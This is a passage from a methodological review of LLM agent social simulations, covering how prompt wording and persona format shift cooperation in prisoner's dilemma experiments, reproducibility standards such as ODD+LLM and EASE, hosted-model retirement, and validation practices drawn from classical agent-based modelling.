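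Another test is to have agents play unfamiliar opponents. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models reason their way through prisoner's dilemma tournaments. Its evidence is that they adapt to opponents they can't have met in training, have distinct playing styles, and explain their moves. The adaptation is the strongest evidence, because distinct styles could come from different training data, and a sensible explanation may not describe what produced the move.

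*The PIMMUR Principles* suggests using models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B, because that text can't describe later experiments. If such a model reproduced a result first published decades after its training text ends, that would rule out recall of the experiment. A failure would be harder to interpret, because these models are small and may perform badly for that reason alone.

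Researchers can apply the same logic to an ablation by running the society with and without the module, in both the familiar wording and a disguised version with the same information and payoffs. Suppose the social awareness module raises agreement by 30 percentage points in the familiar version and by 5 in the disguised one. The 25-point difference is an interaction between the module and the wording, so the experimenter shouldn't credit it to social awareness alone.

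## Whether results survive rewording and reconstruction

Disguising a game rewords the prompt deliberately, but most differences in wording between simulations are accidental. One team describes its agents in a paragraph, another uses a bulleted list, and both report that they gave the agents personas. If such choices change the outcome, an ablation result may hold only for one team's prompt, and a second team that rebuilds the simulation from the published description may get a different result.

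### One persona in three formats

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had pairs of agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both agents chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner got nothing. Both agents ran on the same model and had the same persona, a strategic player who maximizes long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit and stays competitive. They wrote this persona in three formats (a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table) and ran 30 games with each, using the same seeds for all three.

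GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph and 23.0% of the time with the list. The 95% interval for the drop is 62.0 to 88.3 percentage points, which implies a standard deviation between games of about 35 points. The highest possible standard deviation for games that average 23% cooperation is about 42 points, so most pairs with the list probably defected almost throughout, while a few cooperated most of the time.

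| Model | Paragraph to list | Paragraph to table | List to table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 | +74.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | +63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | −6.3 |

Changing the format shifted cooperation by up to 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but by at most 7.7 for DeepSeek. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that format hardly matters.

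Other rewordings had smaller effects. Presenting the history of the game differently changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6.2 percentage points, and describing defection as exploiting the other person raised it by 19.3. Since cooperation can't exceed 100%, the agents in that experiment must have cooperated at most 80.7% of the time under the standard description of the game. Yet agents with the same paragraph persona cooperated 98.2% of the time in the persona experiment. The wording of the printed prompts may explain the difference, because the standard description tells agents to maximize their total points, while the general template asks only for a reasonable action.

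### Do the three versions mean the same thing?

Ye and colleagues call the personas matched, but the prompts in their appendix differ in wording as well as layout.

| Paragraph | List | Table |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses the agent as "a strategic participant" | Starts with the heading "Persona profile" | Has the column headings "Persona" and "Value" |
| Describes it as "focused on maximizing" its payoff | Instructs it to maximize its payoff | Same instruction, labelled "Goal" |
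| Mentions "staying competitive" in a subordinate clause | Has a separate instruction, "Stay strategic and competitive" | Same instruction, labelled "Style" |

An agent given a separate instruction to compete might reasonably compete harder than one that reads about competition in passing. The headline result comes from comparing a paragraph with a list, so it can't show that layout alone changed behaviour.

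The list and the table allow a cleaner comparison because they contain the same four instructions word for word. GPT-5.2 cooperated 74.0 points more with the table than with the list, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 63.3 points more, so a change of layout and a few short labels were enough to alter how much these two models cooperated. The label "Style" arguably changes the meaning by presenting competition as a matter of manner, but few researchers would think to report that label in a paper.

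Gemini behaved almost identically with the list and the table, and cooperated about 36 points less with either than with the paragraph. The words that the list and the table share are a more likely cause of this drop than layout. The same experiment can therefore show that one model is sensitive to layout and another to wording.

### Fixed opponents and copies of the same model

To test whether interaction magnifies the effect of a persona's format, Ye and colleagues also had single agents play four simple programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random, and one, called tit-for-tat, repeats the agent's previous move. They then compared

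sensitivity against programs = average over the four programs of | cooperation with list − cooperation with paragraph |

with the same difference when an agent played a copy of itself. For GPT-5.2, sensitivity was 0.271 against the programs and 0.752 against a copy. Interaction also amplified sensitivity in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini, but reduced it in DeepSeek.

| Model | Paragraph vs list: programs | Paragraph vs list: copy | Paragraph vs table: programs | Paragraph vs table: copy |
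|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.271 | 0.752 | 0.589 | 0.012 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.315 | 0.777 | 0.429 | 0.143 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.070 | 0.357 | 0.074 | 0.360 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.101 | 0.013 | 0.055 | 0.077 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were much more sensitive to the change between paragraph and table when playing against programs than when playing against copies. This is the reverse of amplification, which is easy to explain in this game because one agent's defection gives its partner a reason to defect in the next round.

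The team's earlier paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), helps to explain this. Against the program that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with the paragraph. An agent facing that program earns 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so a gain of 2.00 means that agents with the table defected in almost every round, while those with the paragraph almost always cooperated. Yet in the later experiment, pairs of agents with the table cooperated about 97% of the time. Someone who tested the agents one at a time would have judged the table to be the least cooperative persona and wrongly predicted how pairs would behave.

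The size of the amplification also depends on the choice of programs. Against a program that always defects, agents have good reason to defect whatever their persona's format, so including it probably lowers the average. The two prompts also describe the opponent differently, one as following a fixed policy and the other as a model with the same kind of prompt. An agent might cooperate with a copy before any interaction because it expects the copy to reason as it does. Using the same description of the opponent in both settings would separate the effect of this expectation from the effect of interaction.

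### The same rewording in a social network

Ye and colleagues' second simulation is a social network of 100 agents who discuss whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. Each agent keeps the same opinion for all 15 rounds, sees only its neighbours' posts, and can post, repost, reply or stay silent. The main outcome, stance assortativity, is 0 if agents choose whom to repost or reply to regardless of opinion, and 1 if they respond only to agents who share their opinion.

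When the personas were rewritten from a list to prose, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action in 99.7% of matched decisions, but the same target in only 55.1%. Agents would probably choose some different targets even between two runs with identical wording, because they see different posts once their neighbours' choices diverge. The averages over 30 paired runs are better evidence of the effect of rewording. With prose, agents responded to someone of a different opinion 5.15 percentage points more often, and assortativity was 0.194 lower by the end.

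As in the game, the two versions differed in more than layout. The list gave each agent's opinion as a number from −2 to 2 with a key, and the prose version put it into words. Prose lowered the share of interactions between agents of the same opinion with GPT-5.2 and Gemini but raised it with Claude and DeepSeek, so a researcher can't measure the effect of a rewording in one model and subtract it from results in another.

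For GPT-5.2, rewriting the personas changed assortativity almost three times as much as raising each agent's chance of being active in a round from 0.3 to 0.5, which is a real change to the simulated world. Raising that chance increased assortativity by 0.068 in GPT-5.2 and by 0.103 to 0.108 in the other three models. In those three, rewriting the personas changed assortativity by at most 0.035.

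### Four verdicts on a claim

Ye and colleagues propose an audit card for deciding what such results mean for a particular claim. The researcher writes down the claim, chooses which parts of the simulation to vary, and records in advance what would count as the claim surviving. Each variation is either relevant, meaning that it corresponds to a real difference in the thing being modelled, or irrelevant. The audit ends in one of four verdicts:

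| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Robust | The claim survives every variation tested, with enough coverage and precision |
| Scope-limited | The claim holds only under some of the relevant conditions |
| Implementation-sensitive | Irrelevant choices substantially change the conclusion |
| Inconclusive | Coverage or precision is too low to judge |

The claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably in the prisoner's dilemma was rated implementation-sensitive because the result changed with the persona format. The claim that the social network produces echo chambers was rated inconclusive because the team measured how much the agents favoured their own side but had not decided beforehand how much would count as an echo chamber.

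A result in their earlier paper would fit the scope-limited verdict. Interactions between agents of the same opinion made up 46.2% of the total when like-minded agents were barely more likely than others to be neighbours, and about 54% in two networks with more like-minded neighbours. A claim that agents mostly respond to their own side would therefore hold only in those two networks.

Two researchers could reach different verdicts from the same numbers if they disagree about which variations are irrelevant. Ye and colleagues classify the agents' activity rate as irrelevant to echo chambers, but people differ in how often they use social media. If activity is relevant, its effect narrows the claim instead of counting against the simulation. The card requires researchers to write down their classification and their reasons, but it doesn't settle that disagreement.

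### Comparing a module's effect with harmless rewording

Experimenters can audit an ablation in the same way. Suppose an experimenter tests planning in the hypothetical village using three versions of the villagers' descriptions that readers consider equivalent.

| Villagers' descriptions | Attendance, full design | Attendance without planning | Effect of planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 7 | 4 | 3 |
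| List | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Table | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Planning raises attendance under every format, so the finding survives. It does so even though changing the format moves attendance by up to 4 villagers, more than planning's average effect of 3. A finding can survive a shift in both averages as long as the difference between the two conditions remains. If planning's effects under the three formats had been 3, 0 and −2, the claim that planning raises attendance would hold only for villagers described in paragraphs.

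The experimenter can check whether the module's effect is larger than that of an arbitrary edit by rewording the full design's prompt in several ways that keep its meaning, then measuring how far each rewording moves the outcome. If removing planning were just another such edit, the chance that it moved the outcome further than all 19 rewordings would be 1 in 20, or 1 in 5 with only four rewordings. People who haven't seen the results should judge whether the rewordings are equivalent, since an experimenter could otherwise discard any that turned out to matter.

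Twenty extra conditions would require too many runs for most agent societies. A design that needs fewer runs gives each pair of runs its own wording. With ten pairs, the experimenter writes ten versions of the descriptions and runs each one with and without planning. This takes no more runs than repeating one wording ten times, and the confidence interval then reflects variation between wordings as well as between runs. The interval will be wider, as it should be, if planning's effect depends on the wording.

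The same check applies to the choice of model. Sarangi and colleagues rebuilt a published echo-chamber simulation and compared its two-stage memory, which summarizes recent events and then merges them into a long-term record, with a simpler one. With GPT-4o mini, the correlation between an agent's belief and its neighbours' beliefs was 0.411 with the two-stage memory and 0.193 with the simpler one. With Qwen3.5-4B, the correlations were −0.110 and 0.034, respectively. If the published ± figures are standard deviations over five runs, the two-stage memory's lower correlation with Qwen could be due to chance, but the 0.36 difference between its effects in the two models is hard to explain that way. An ablation run only with GPT-4o mini would not have shown that the effect of memory also depends on the model.

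### Rebuilding the naming game from its description

A multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, repeats a study under the different defensible choices its researchers could have made and reports the whole range of results. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, applied the method to the naming game, in which populations of agents settle on a shared letter. They wrote a baseline from their best reading of the original paper and varied six choices that anyone rebuilding the game would have to make. The original paper settles four of these in its supplement and one in its main text, leaving only the treatment of unreadable answers open.

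Each version had 24 agents, two letters (M and Q) and 20 runs. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the original study didn't use, at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0.5. Before the full runs, the researchers also questioned single agents with prepared histories. The second column of the table shows how much more readily an agent returned to M than to Q after two failures.

| Version | Single-agent lean towards M | Runs ending on M | Rounds to 95% success |
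|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +0.200 | 7 of 20 | 16.1 |
| History told as a narrative | +0.063 | 9 of 20 | 15.6 |
| History in JSON, a data format | −0.040 | 6 of 20 | 17.6 |
| Oldest events first | +0.021 | 9 of 20 | 19.9 |
| Score counted from the start | +0.217 | 7 of 20 | 14.9 |
| Every agent paired in every round | +0.257 | 11 of 20 | 19.4 |
| Random choice after an unreadable answer, without asking again | +0.227 | 7 of 20 | 15.3 |
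| Agent addressed as a player | −0.243 | 20 of 20 | 5.3 |

In the original prompt, the model is an outside observer who predicts what Player 1 will do. The last version instead tells the model that it is playing. The share of runs ending on M rose from 0.35 to 1.00, and agreement came three times as fast. Downes and colleagues say that this version misses an instruction and is not a defensible reading of the paper. The mistake is easy to make, because most people writing a prompt for a game would address the model as a player.

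The other six versions stayed within noise of the baseline, but 20 runs are enough to detect only large differences. By the usual approximation, an 80% chance of detection would require the share to rise from 0.35 to about 0.75. The analysis also changed one choice at a time, testing 8 of 96 possible combinations, so it couldn't find interactions between choices.

In the single-agent tests, changing the rule for pairing agents or the rule for unreadable answers can't affect one agent's reply to a prepared history, so the differences of 0.057 and 0.027 from the baseline in those two versions are noise. Switching the history to JSON changed the lean by 0.240, which is much larger, so the format almost certainly affected individual agents.

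The single-agent tests didn't predict what the populations would do. Agents addressed as players leaned towards Q when tested alone, but all 20 of their populations chose M. Their preference before any history doesn't explain this either. They initially picked M 58.7% of the time, less often than baseline agents (68.0%), yet most baseline populations ended on Q.

The original finding that populations form a convention held in all eight versions, which used a model not tested in the original study. The finding that populations favour one particular letter did not clearly reappear in the baseline or in any of the six versions that kept the observer. Too many things changed at once for this to confirm or refute the original result.

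### What 28 papers leave to guesswork

Downes and colleagues then reviewed 28 published simulations, checking whether a reader could determine each detail from the paper and its linked material or would have to guess. They looked at how the software builds the prompt for the agents' main decision and how it turns the model's answer into an action. Of 306 scores for these details, 236 (77%) were below fully determined, including scores for details the paper described in part. None of the 28 papers fully specified its main model call. Of the papers scored on a more basic detail, the number of simulation runs, 37% didn't report it.

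One person did all the scoring with a new set of criteria, so the 77% is a rough figure. The missing details also differ in importance. In the rebuilt naming game, only 0.4% of answers were unreadable, so the rule for handling them could hardly matter. It might matter in a prisoner's dilemma, because Ye and colleagues' software counts an answer as a defection if it is still unreadable after one retry. If one persona format produced more unreadable answers than another, it would appear to make agents less cooperative. Reporting the failure rate for each condition takes one line and would show whether this happened.

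Downes and colleagues propose a standard format for such details, ODD+LLM. It extends ODD, the usual template for describing agent-based models, with five blocks covering the agent's architecture, its identity, the model's settings, each model call and the validation. For each call, researchers give the exact text, the order of its parts, how much history it includes, how the software reads the answer and what happens when it can't. A configuration file can serve as most of this documentation. The team hasn't yet tested whether people rebuild simulations more accurately from such a description, and the naming game used only six of its items.

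### EASE and the value of explicit settings

A written template can still come to differ from the software it describes. EASE, which Sarangi and colleagues published in May 2026, avoids this by running the simulation directly from the description. In their open-source program, SiliSocS, researchers choose the environment, agents, engine and evaluation in text files. The program saves each run's complete settings, seeds and event log. A separate study file links each run to the hypothesis it tests, the component that varies and the components that stay fixed. To remove a module, the researcher changes an entry in a file, and anyone can compare the old and new files to see whether anything else changed.

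One of their case studies shows why the settings held fixed need as much attention as the setting being varied. The researchers tested whether a recommendation algorithm makes simulated social-media users more active than a chronological feed does, using ten runs per condition.

| Setting (Qwen3.5-4B agents) | Actions with chronological feed | Actions with recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| At most 12 actions per turn | 11.21 | 11.41 |
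| At most 20 actions per turn | 15.60 | 16.91 |
| At most 20, with strict advice to act realistically and reasoning before acting | 2.11 | 2.14 |

With a limit of 12 actions, agents in both conditions were close to the maximum, so the algorithm had little room to make a difference. Raising the limit revealed a significant effect. But more than 15 actions in response to ten posts is implausible for a person, and the effect disappeared when the researchers made the agents behave more realistically. An ablation can likewise miss a module's effect if a setting chosen for convenience keeps the outcome near its ceiling.

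Explicit settings can still be poorly chosen. Sarangi and colleagues acknowledge that users can write prompts that produce the result they want. Someone who reads the configuration file at least has a chance to notice such prompts.

### When the code survives and the model doesn't

Readers can resolve most questions about prompts and parsers from shared code, but running it may not reproduce the published numbers. Sarangi and colleagues' version of the echo-chamber simulation closely matched the original in one type of network, where polarization rose by 0.590 compared with the published 0.584. In random networks it rose by 0.460, about half the published 0.936. When they ran the original code, the results also differed from the published ones, although the general trends held.

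Ye and colleagues' two papers also report different results for the same change. In the May paper, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five raised assortativity by 0.030, a significant increase. In the October paper, it raised assortativity by 0.001, with an interval from −0.018 to 0.021. The team's switch to a different significance test can't explain the difference, because the test doesn't affect the estimate. Chance, revised code or a change in the hosted model could each explain it.

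More runs can average out the noise from servers that answer identical requests differently, but they can't correct for a change to a hosted model that shifts the average itself. Some services provide a fingerprint that identifies the exact build of a model, but none of the 28 papers recorded one. Downes and colleagues couldn't record one for their own experiment because the Amazon service they used doesn't provide it. Researchers can still check for changes by sending the model a fixed set of test prompts at the start and end of a study. Alternating between conditions during the study also helps, because an update then affects both.

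Model retirement is harder to work around. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model, but many papers take longer than that to get through review. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated access afterwards.

Nobody can rerun Smallville on its original model through OpenAI's standard service. The paper appeared in April 2023, before OpenAI announced the first update to gpt-3.5-turbo that June, so the town almost certainly ran on the original version, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI shut that version down on 13 September 2024. The recommended replacement was "gpt-3.5-turbo", a name that by then referred to a later version. Code that used the short name would have kept working but switched to a different model without warning. OpenAI scheduled the last version of gpt-3.5-turbo for shutdown on 23 October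 2026.

The GPT-4o model used in Project Sid may remain available for a short time. The project's report appeared around the start of November 2024, when two dated versions of GPT-4o existed. OpenAI scheduled the May 2024 version for shutdown on 23 October 2026 and will withdraw the August version on 14 January 2027, so anyone repeating the ablations on the August version would have to do so before then.

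GPT-4o mini, the default model in CitySim, shuts down on the same day. Sarangi and colleagues also used it for the main results of their echo-chamber study. Their configuration files will still record every setting, but nobody will be able to repeat those runs through the standard service. Their runs with Qwen3.5-4B will remain repeatable because its weights are public and anyone can keep a copy. Researchers who prefer a hosted model for their main experiment can keep the central ablation repeatable by also running it on an open model and storing the weights with the code. Publishing the full logs would also let others rescore the original runs after the hosted model is gone, though not test the effect of removing a different module.

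## What agent-based modelling requires of a simulation

A simulated society that anyone can rerun may still explain nothing outside itself. Researchers who build agent-based models have dealt with this problem since the 1970s. These models simulate many interacting agents, which in classical versions follow explicit rules written by the modeller. The researchers have worked out what such a simulation can explain and how to check it, and much of this also applies to societies of AI agents.

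### A segregated town from one mild preference

The economist Thomas Schelling described the best-known example of an agent-based model in 1971. Two kinds of residents live on a grid with some empty squares. Each resident moves to an empty square if too few of the neighbours on the surrounding squares are of the same kind. This repeats until everyone is content.

In the NetLogo version of Schelling's segregation model, residents who want at least 30% of their neighbours to be like them end up with about 70% on average, up from about 50% at the start. None of them wants a segregated town, but each move changes two neighbourhoods and can make other residents discontented.

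The model shows that a mild preference and the freedom to move are enough to produce segregation. It is also easy to ablate. If the modeller sets the required share to zero, nobody moves and the town stays mixed. Nothing else in the program could sort the residents, so the modeller knows exactly which mechanism the ablation removed.

In 1999 the modeller Joshua Epstein made this style of explanation a standard: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." For Epstein, explaining a social pattern requires researchers to state rules for individual agents and show that those rules produce the pattern. He considered this necessary but not sufficient, because different rules can produce the same pattern.

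Suppose that residents don't care who lives next door, but banks lend to each group only in certain districts. The town still becomes segregated, even though its residents have no preference that an ablation could remove. Ablating Schelling's model can't show whether a real city is more like his town or this one. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, make the same point about the whole method, and note that Schelling's model leaves out established explanations such as structural racism and discriminatory lending. Similarly, Itkin's two simple rules roughly reproduced attendance at Smallville's party without planning or reflection.

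### Checking the rules and their settings

Modellers first verify that the program carries out the rules they intended. Suppose a program for Schelling's model wrongly counts empty squares as neighbours of the other kind. If a resident has two similar neighbours, two different ones and four empty squares, the share of similar neighbours should be 50%, but the program calculates 25%. A resident who wants at least 30% then moves out of a satisfactory home. A test with one resident and known neighbours would catch the mistake. The same kind of test works for the software around a language model, such as the code that builds prompts and reads answers, but not for the agent's decisions, because nobody wrote a rule to compare them with.

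Researchers can still check whether an agent's decisions follow a particular rule by comparing them with the rule's results. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024) used a classic model of opinions in which each agent adopts the average view of those neighbours who don't differ too much from it. An agent at −0.75 with neighbours at −0.8, −0.7 and 0.5 ignores the third and stays at −0.75. The researchers turned the numbers into written posts, had a language model update the agent's opinion based on them, converted the answer back into a number and compared it with the formula's result. Some prompts produced results close to the formula's, but small changes in wording and even extra spaces affected the match. Newer models may do better, and the same procedure could test this.

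The next check is calibration, which means choosing a model's settings to fit data. The Bass model of how new products spread is a simple case. In the version for agents that Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026), in *Too human to model*, describe, a person adopts the product in a given year if

x₁ < p or x₂ < q × (share of neighbours who have adopted)

where x₁ and x₂ are new random numbers between 0 and 1, p is the influence of advertising and q that of neighbours. A modeller could fit p and q to the first five years of sales and test the model on the next five. Language-model agents have no setting that corresponds to q. Researchers adjust the prompts instead, and Larooij and Törnberg found that they generally do so to make the agents more plausible. The settings around the language model, such as how many agents are active each day, can still be calibrated to data.

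Global sensitivity analysis varies all the uncertain settings together and measures how much of the variation in the outcome each one accounts for. The first-order Sobol index of setting i is

Sᵢ = Var( E[Y | Xᵢ] ) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average outcome for a given value of setting i while all the other settings vary. The index is the variance of that average divided by the total variance of the outcome.

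In the earlier village example, the harvest was 20 with neither module, 25 with planning alone, 50 with memory alone and 80 with both. If each module is independently present half of the time, the average harvest is 22.5 without memory and 65 with it. The variance of those two averages is 452 and the total variance of the harvest is 567, so memory's first-order index is 0.80. Planning's is 0.13. The remaining 0.07 comes from the interaction between the two modules, which first-order indices leave out. A factorial ablation is therefore a small sensitivity analysis in which every setting has two values.

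The method carries over to agent societies, and the wording of a prompt can be one of the settings if researchers draw it from a list. The main obstacle is cost. A widely used design needs N × (k + 2) runs for k settings, so five settings with N = 1,000 require 7,000 runs. Larooij and Törnberg calculate that a run of 100,000 short model calls cost $5 with GPT-4.1 nano at June 2025 prices, and $100 with the larger GPT-4.1. At those prices the analysis would cost $35,000 or $700,000. (They put a sweep of 1,000 runs with the larger model at half a million dollars, but by their own figures it comes to $100,000.)

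### Several patterns, several teams

One pattern rarely identifies a rule, so modellers try to match several at once. Schelling's town and the town with biased banks could both fit a map of where people live. But only Schelling's rule implies that people with few similar neighbours move more often, so records of who moved could distinguish the two. This safeguard transfers well to agent societies, but a language model's training data may include descriptions of the patterns, so data that were unpublished when the model was trained make a stronger test.

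Independent replication is another safeguard. In 1996 Robert Axtell, Robert Axelrod and colleagues used a different modelling system to reproduce Axelrod's model of how culture spreads. They distinguished three degrees of agreement: identical numbers, the same distribution of results, and the same relationship between inputs and results. A rebuilt agent society on a hosted language model will rarely give identical numbers, but it can reach the other two degrees if both teams run their versions enough times. Researchers can also compare a language-model society with a rule-based model of the same phenomenon to see whether the more expensive language-model agents add anything.

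The field adopted the ODD (Overview, Design concepts and Details) template to make replication possible. For Schelling's model, an ODD description would specify, for example, whether residents move one at a time or all at once, since two residents moving at once could choose the same square. A complete ODD description of a rule-based model determines how its agents behave. ODD+LLM adds the prompts and model settings, but no written description can contain the language model's responses.

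### Removing a rule and removing a module

In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, p is 0.01 and q is 0.15. A person with four adopters among ten neighbours has a 6.9% chance of adopting in a given year. If the modeller deletes the second half of the rule, the chance falls to 1% because neighbours no longer have any influence.

Zeng and colleagues then present a thought experiment, without data, in which the model is rebuilt with language-model agents, including an enthusiast called Novy and a traditionalist called Stony. The two can't talk for a whole simulated year, so one conversation has to represent all the conversations they would have had. The modeller has to keep it short and about the product, then decide how it leads to a purchase. The conversation is unnecessary if the prompt gives Stony a threshold and the share of friends who have adopted the product. Without that information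 in the prompt, nobody can state the rule by which Stony decides, so the model no longer has a known mechanism.

Suppose an experimenter removes Stony's module for weighing friends' opinions. The language model has learned from many texts in which people buy what their friends buy, so Stony may still follow a friend whose purchase appears anywhere in the prompt. The ablation would then show no effect, even though friends influence the decision. It would measure what the module adds to behaviour the model already produces, not the effect of social influence.

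Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, found that agents can show social behaviour even when their social components are left out. Their simplest GPT-4o agents had no personality and no component for thinking about other people, yet every one of them, when given the chance, paid $2 to punish a stranger who had kept $10 instead of sharing it.

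Researchers can regain a known mechanism by replacing the agents with measured choice probabilities, as one study of the naming game did. They can then delete parts of the resulting model cleanly, and it takes little enough computation to run thousands of times. But the approach works only if a few variables can summarize an agent's situation, as they can for five remembered rounds of a two-letter game. Two days of a Smallville agent's memories are too complex to summarize this way.

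### What published simulations check

Larooij and Törnberg's review is the journal version of the review cited earlier for its count of purely subjective validations. They searched a database in March 2025, followed up references, and kept 35 papers that aim to simulate human social behaviour with several interacting language-model agents, including the Smallville and Project Sid papers. One person classified how each paper tested its simulation.

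| What the simulation was compared with | Main method | Supporting method |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known social patterns, without a quantitative benchmark | 14 | 6 |
| Judgement by people or language models | 12 | 2 |
| Data from people | 12 | 4 |
| Other simulations | 2 | 5 |
| Itself, under changed settings | 1 | 3 |

Subjective assessment was a main method in 22 of the 35 papers. Some papers had more than one main method, so the counts add up to 41. Most studies relied on a single run. Comparing a simulation with data from people didn't always help either, because some researchers tested something other than what the simulation was meant to show. If a simulation is meant to show how a recommendation algorithm affects sharing, for example, realistic prose is little evidence that it models sharing accurately.

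Larooij and Törnberg argue that a simple model like Schelling's contributes to theory because its mechanism is transparent, and a carefully calibrated model contributes evidence because it fits the world. In their view, simulations with language models currently have neither a transparent mechanism nor a good fit to the world, though they may be useful for trying out ideas. This conclusion is fair for most of the sample but too strong as a general rule, since a simulation can fit data in some respects and researchers can extract simple rules from some agents.

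Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They define these simulations as using language models to produce accurate, verifiable data that can replace data from human participants. This would be useful because recruiting people is slow and expensive, and some experiments on them are impossible. Their definition doesn't require the simulated participants to be agents or to interact. The method could therefore work for questionnaires even if errors build up when the same simulated people form a society.

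In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) accept the method but want to limit what researchers claim from it. Their main concern is that language models tend to act like an average person. In a game where players try to guess two thirds of the average guess, GPT-4 agents often chose 33, 50 and 66, as people do, but chose the numbers in between much less often than people do. Wu and colleagues propose that when agents are right on average but vary too little, researchers should claim only qualitative, group-level patterns. Exact proportions need more caution, and individual agents' histories mean little. If the average is also wrong, the simulation may not be a guide to people at all.

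Of the 21 prominent papers in their own review, 14 compared agents with people. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked how much behaviour varied, and most of those found too little variation. Robustness checks were more common than in the other review, with 20 of the 21 papers varying at least one setting. Both findings can be true because a team can try several prompts and run each one once. The proposed limits are sensible, but they don't ensure that claims about interventions are correct. Li found that realistic simulated survey responses can still give the wrong treatment effects.

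In *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025) recommend language-model agents more for exploration, training and serious games than for explanation or prediction. They suggest combining language models with rule-based agents in established modelling software, which would keep part of the mechanism visible. They also warn that safety training can make language-model agents too agreeable to show conflict, so a simulation might miss a plausible catastrophe.

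### Thirty runs against thirty months of a real forum

*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* uses an uncensored model, Dolphin Mistral 24B, to avoid that problem. It simulates the technology forum of Voat, a site similar to Reddit. It sets the number of agents, their turnover and their activity using ten 30-day periods of real data. It then compares 30 runs of the simulation with 30 other periods, so calibration and testing use separate data.

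| Over 30 days | Simulation | Voat | 99% intervals overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New discussion threads | 593 | 569 | yes |
| Users | 610 | 591 | yes |
| Daily active users | 37.3 | 32.7 | yes |
| Comments | 904 | 733 | no |
| Average toxicity (0 to 1) | 0.143 | 0.119 | no |
| Core members, as share of the largest connected group | 19.6% | 5.1% | no |

The simulation did best on quantities close to the ones the team had calibrated, and worse on the structure that the agents' interactions produced. On the real forum, the most active 1% of users typically started 30.4% of the threads, compared with 5.1% in the simulation.

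Overlapping intervals are also a lenient test. For daily active users, a t-test based on the published figures gives p of about 0.02, so the two averages probably differ despite the overlap. Voat's intervals are wide because its months differed so much. The number of users varied almost six times as much between real periods as between simulated ones, so the simulation matched a typical month but not the variation between months.

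Checking several patterns exposed errors that a single average would have hidden. Simulated opening posts were nearly four times as toxic as real ones, while simulated comments were about 15% less toxic than real ones. These errors partly cancelled out, so overall toxicity was only moderately too high.

The agents had no memory of their own, and the team thinks this helps explain why the same pairs of users interacted less often than on Voat. They propose adding memory only if it improves the fit on these measures. This test would be an unusually informative ablation, because it would compare the simulation with the forum's records instead of relying on a judge model's scores.

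### Adding components until agents behave like people

Cross and colleagues ran the ablation in reverse, starting with a simple agent and adding components only when it failed to reproduce results from experiments with people. They then used the successful design to predict the outcome of new experiments.

They first tried to reproduce the finding that people trust someone who pays to punish selfishness, and that such punishers really are more trustworthy. The simplest agents all punished, so there were no non-punishers to compare them with. Giving the agents personas produced some non-punishers, but the agents still sent them about as much money as they sent punishers. When an added step asked the agents to consider the other player's mind, they sent punishers 22% more. The test without this step had 100 observations and the test with it had 400, but the smaller sample doesn't explain the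 difference. With 100 observations, an effect of the same size would have given a t of about 3, and the actual value was −0.6.

The second target was a game in which groups of four contribute to a common fund. People contribute more when they can gossip about one another, and more still when they can also exclude someone. Cross and colleagues listed six effects to reproduce. The design from the first study reproduced three, and with an added step that prompted agents to think strategically about their long-term earnings, it reproduced five. The agents still did not reproduce the gradual decline in contributions that people showed when they could gossip but not exclude anyone. Adding a step about emotions made the fit worse.

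This is a better use of modules than adding them all and checking whether the result looks believable, because every design could have failed to match the human results. But choosing components until the agents match known results is a form of calibration. The researchers confirmed that the final design still reproduced the first experiment, which is some protection against overfitting. Still, that design is only the smallest successful set among the few they tried, with one language model, and other components might have worked as well. The strategy step also comes close to building in the result, since players who think only of their own earnings will stop contributing when nobody can punish them. The tests for the second game apparently treat 120 agents as independent, although they came from five runs.

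The real test of the simulation would be to check its new predictions against people's behaviour. For example, 64.8% of agents punished selfishness when others would know about the punishment, and 48.9% did when nobody would know. Cross and colleagues interpret the 16-point difference as the share of punishment that people carry out to protect their reputation. They have not run the experiment with people, so the result describes only GPT-4o agents so far.

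### Knowing a result without reproducing it

A natural response to a failed replication is to give the agents more knowledge about people. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, tested whether that helps. They argue that a simulated society can be inaccurate even if each agent is accurate individually. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1 at random, and the second can then revise their choice. Suppose also that a human second player who sees the first player's choice copies it, while a simulated one picks the opposite. Each player chooses 0 and 1 equally often, so the simulated players match the human ones individually. But showing the choice raises agreement from 50% to 100% among people and lowers it from 50% to 0% in the simulation.

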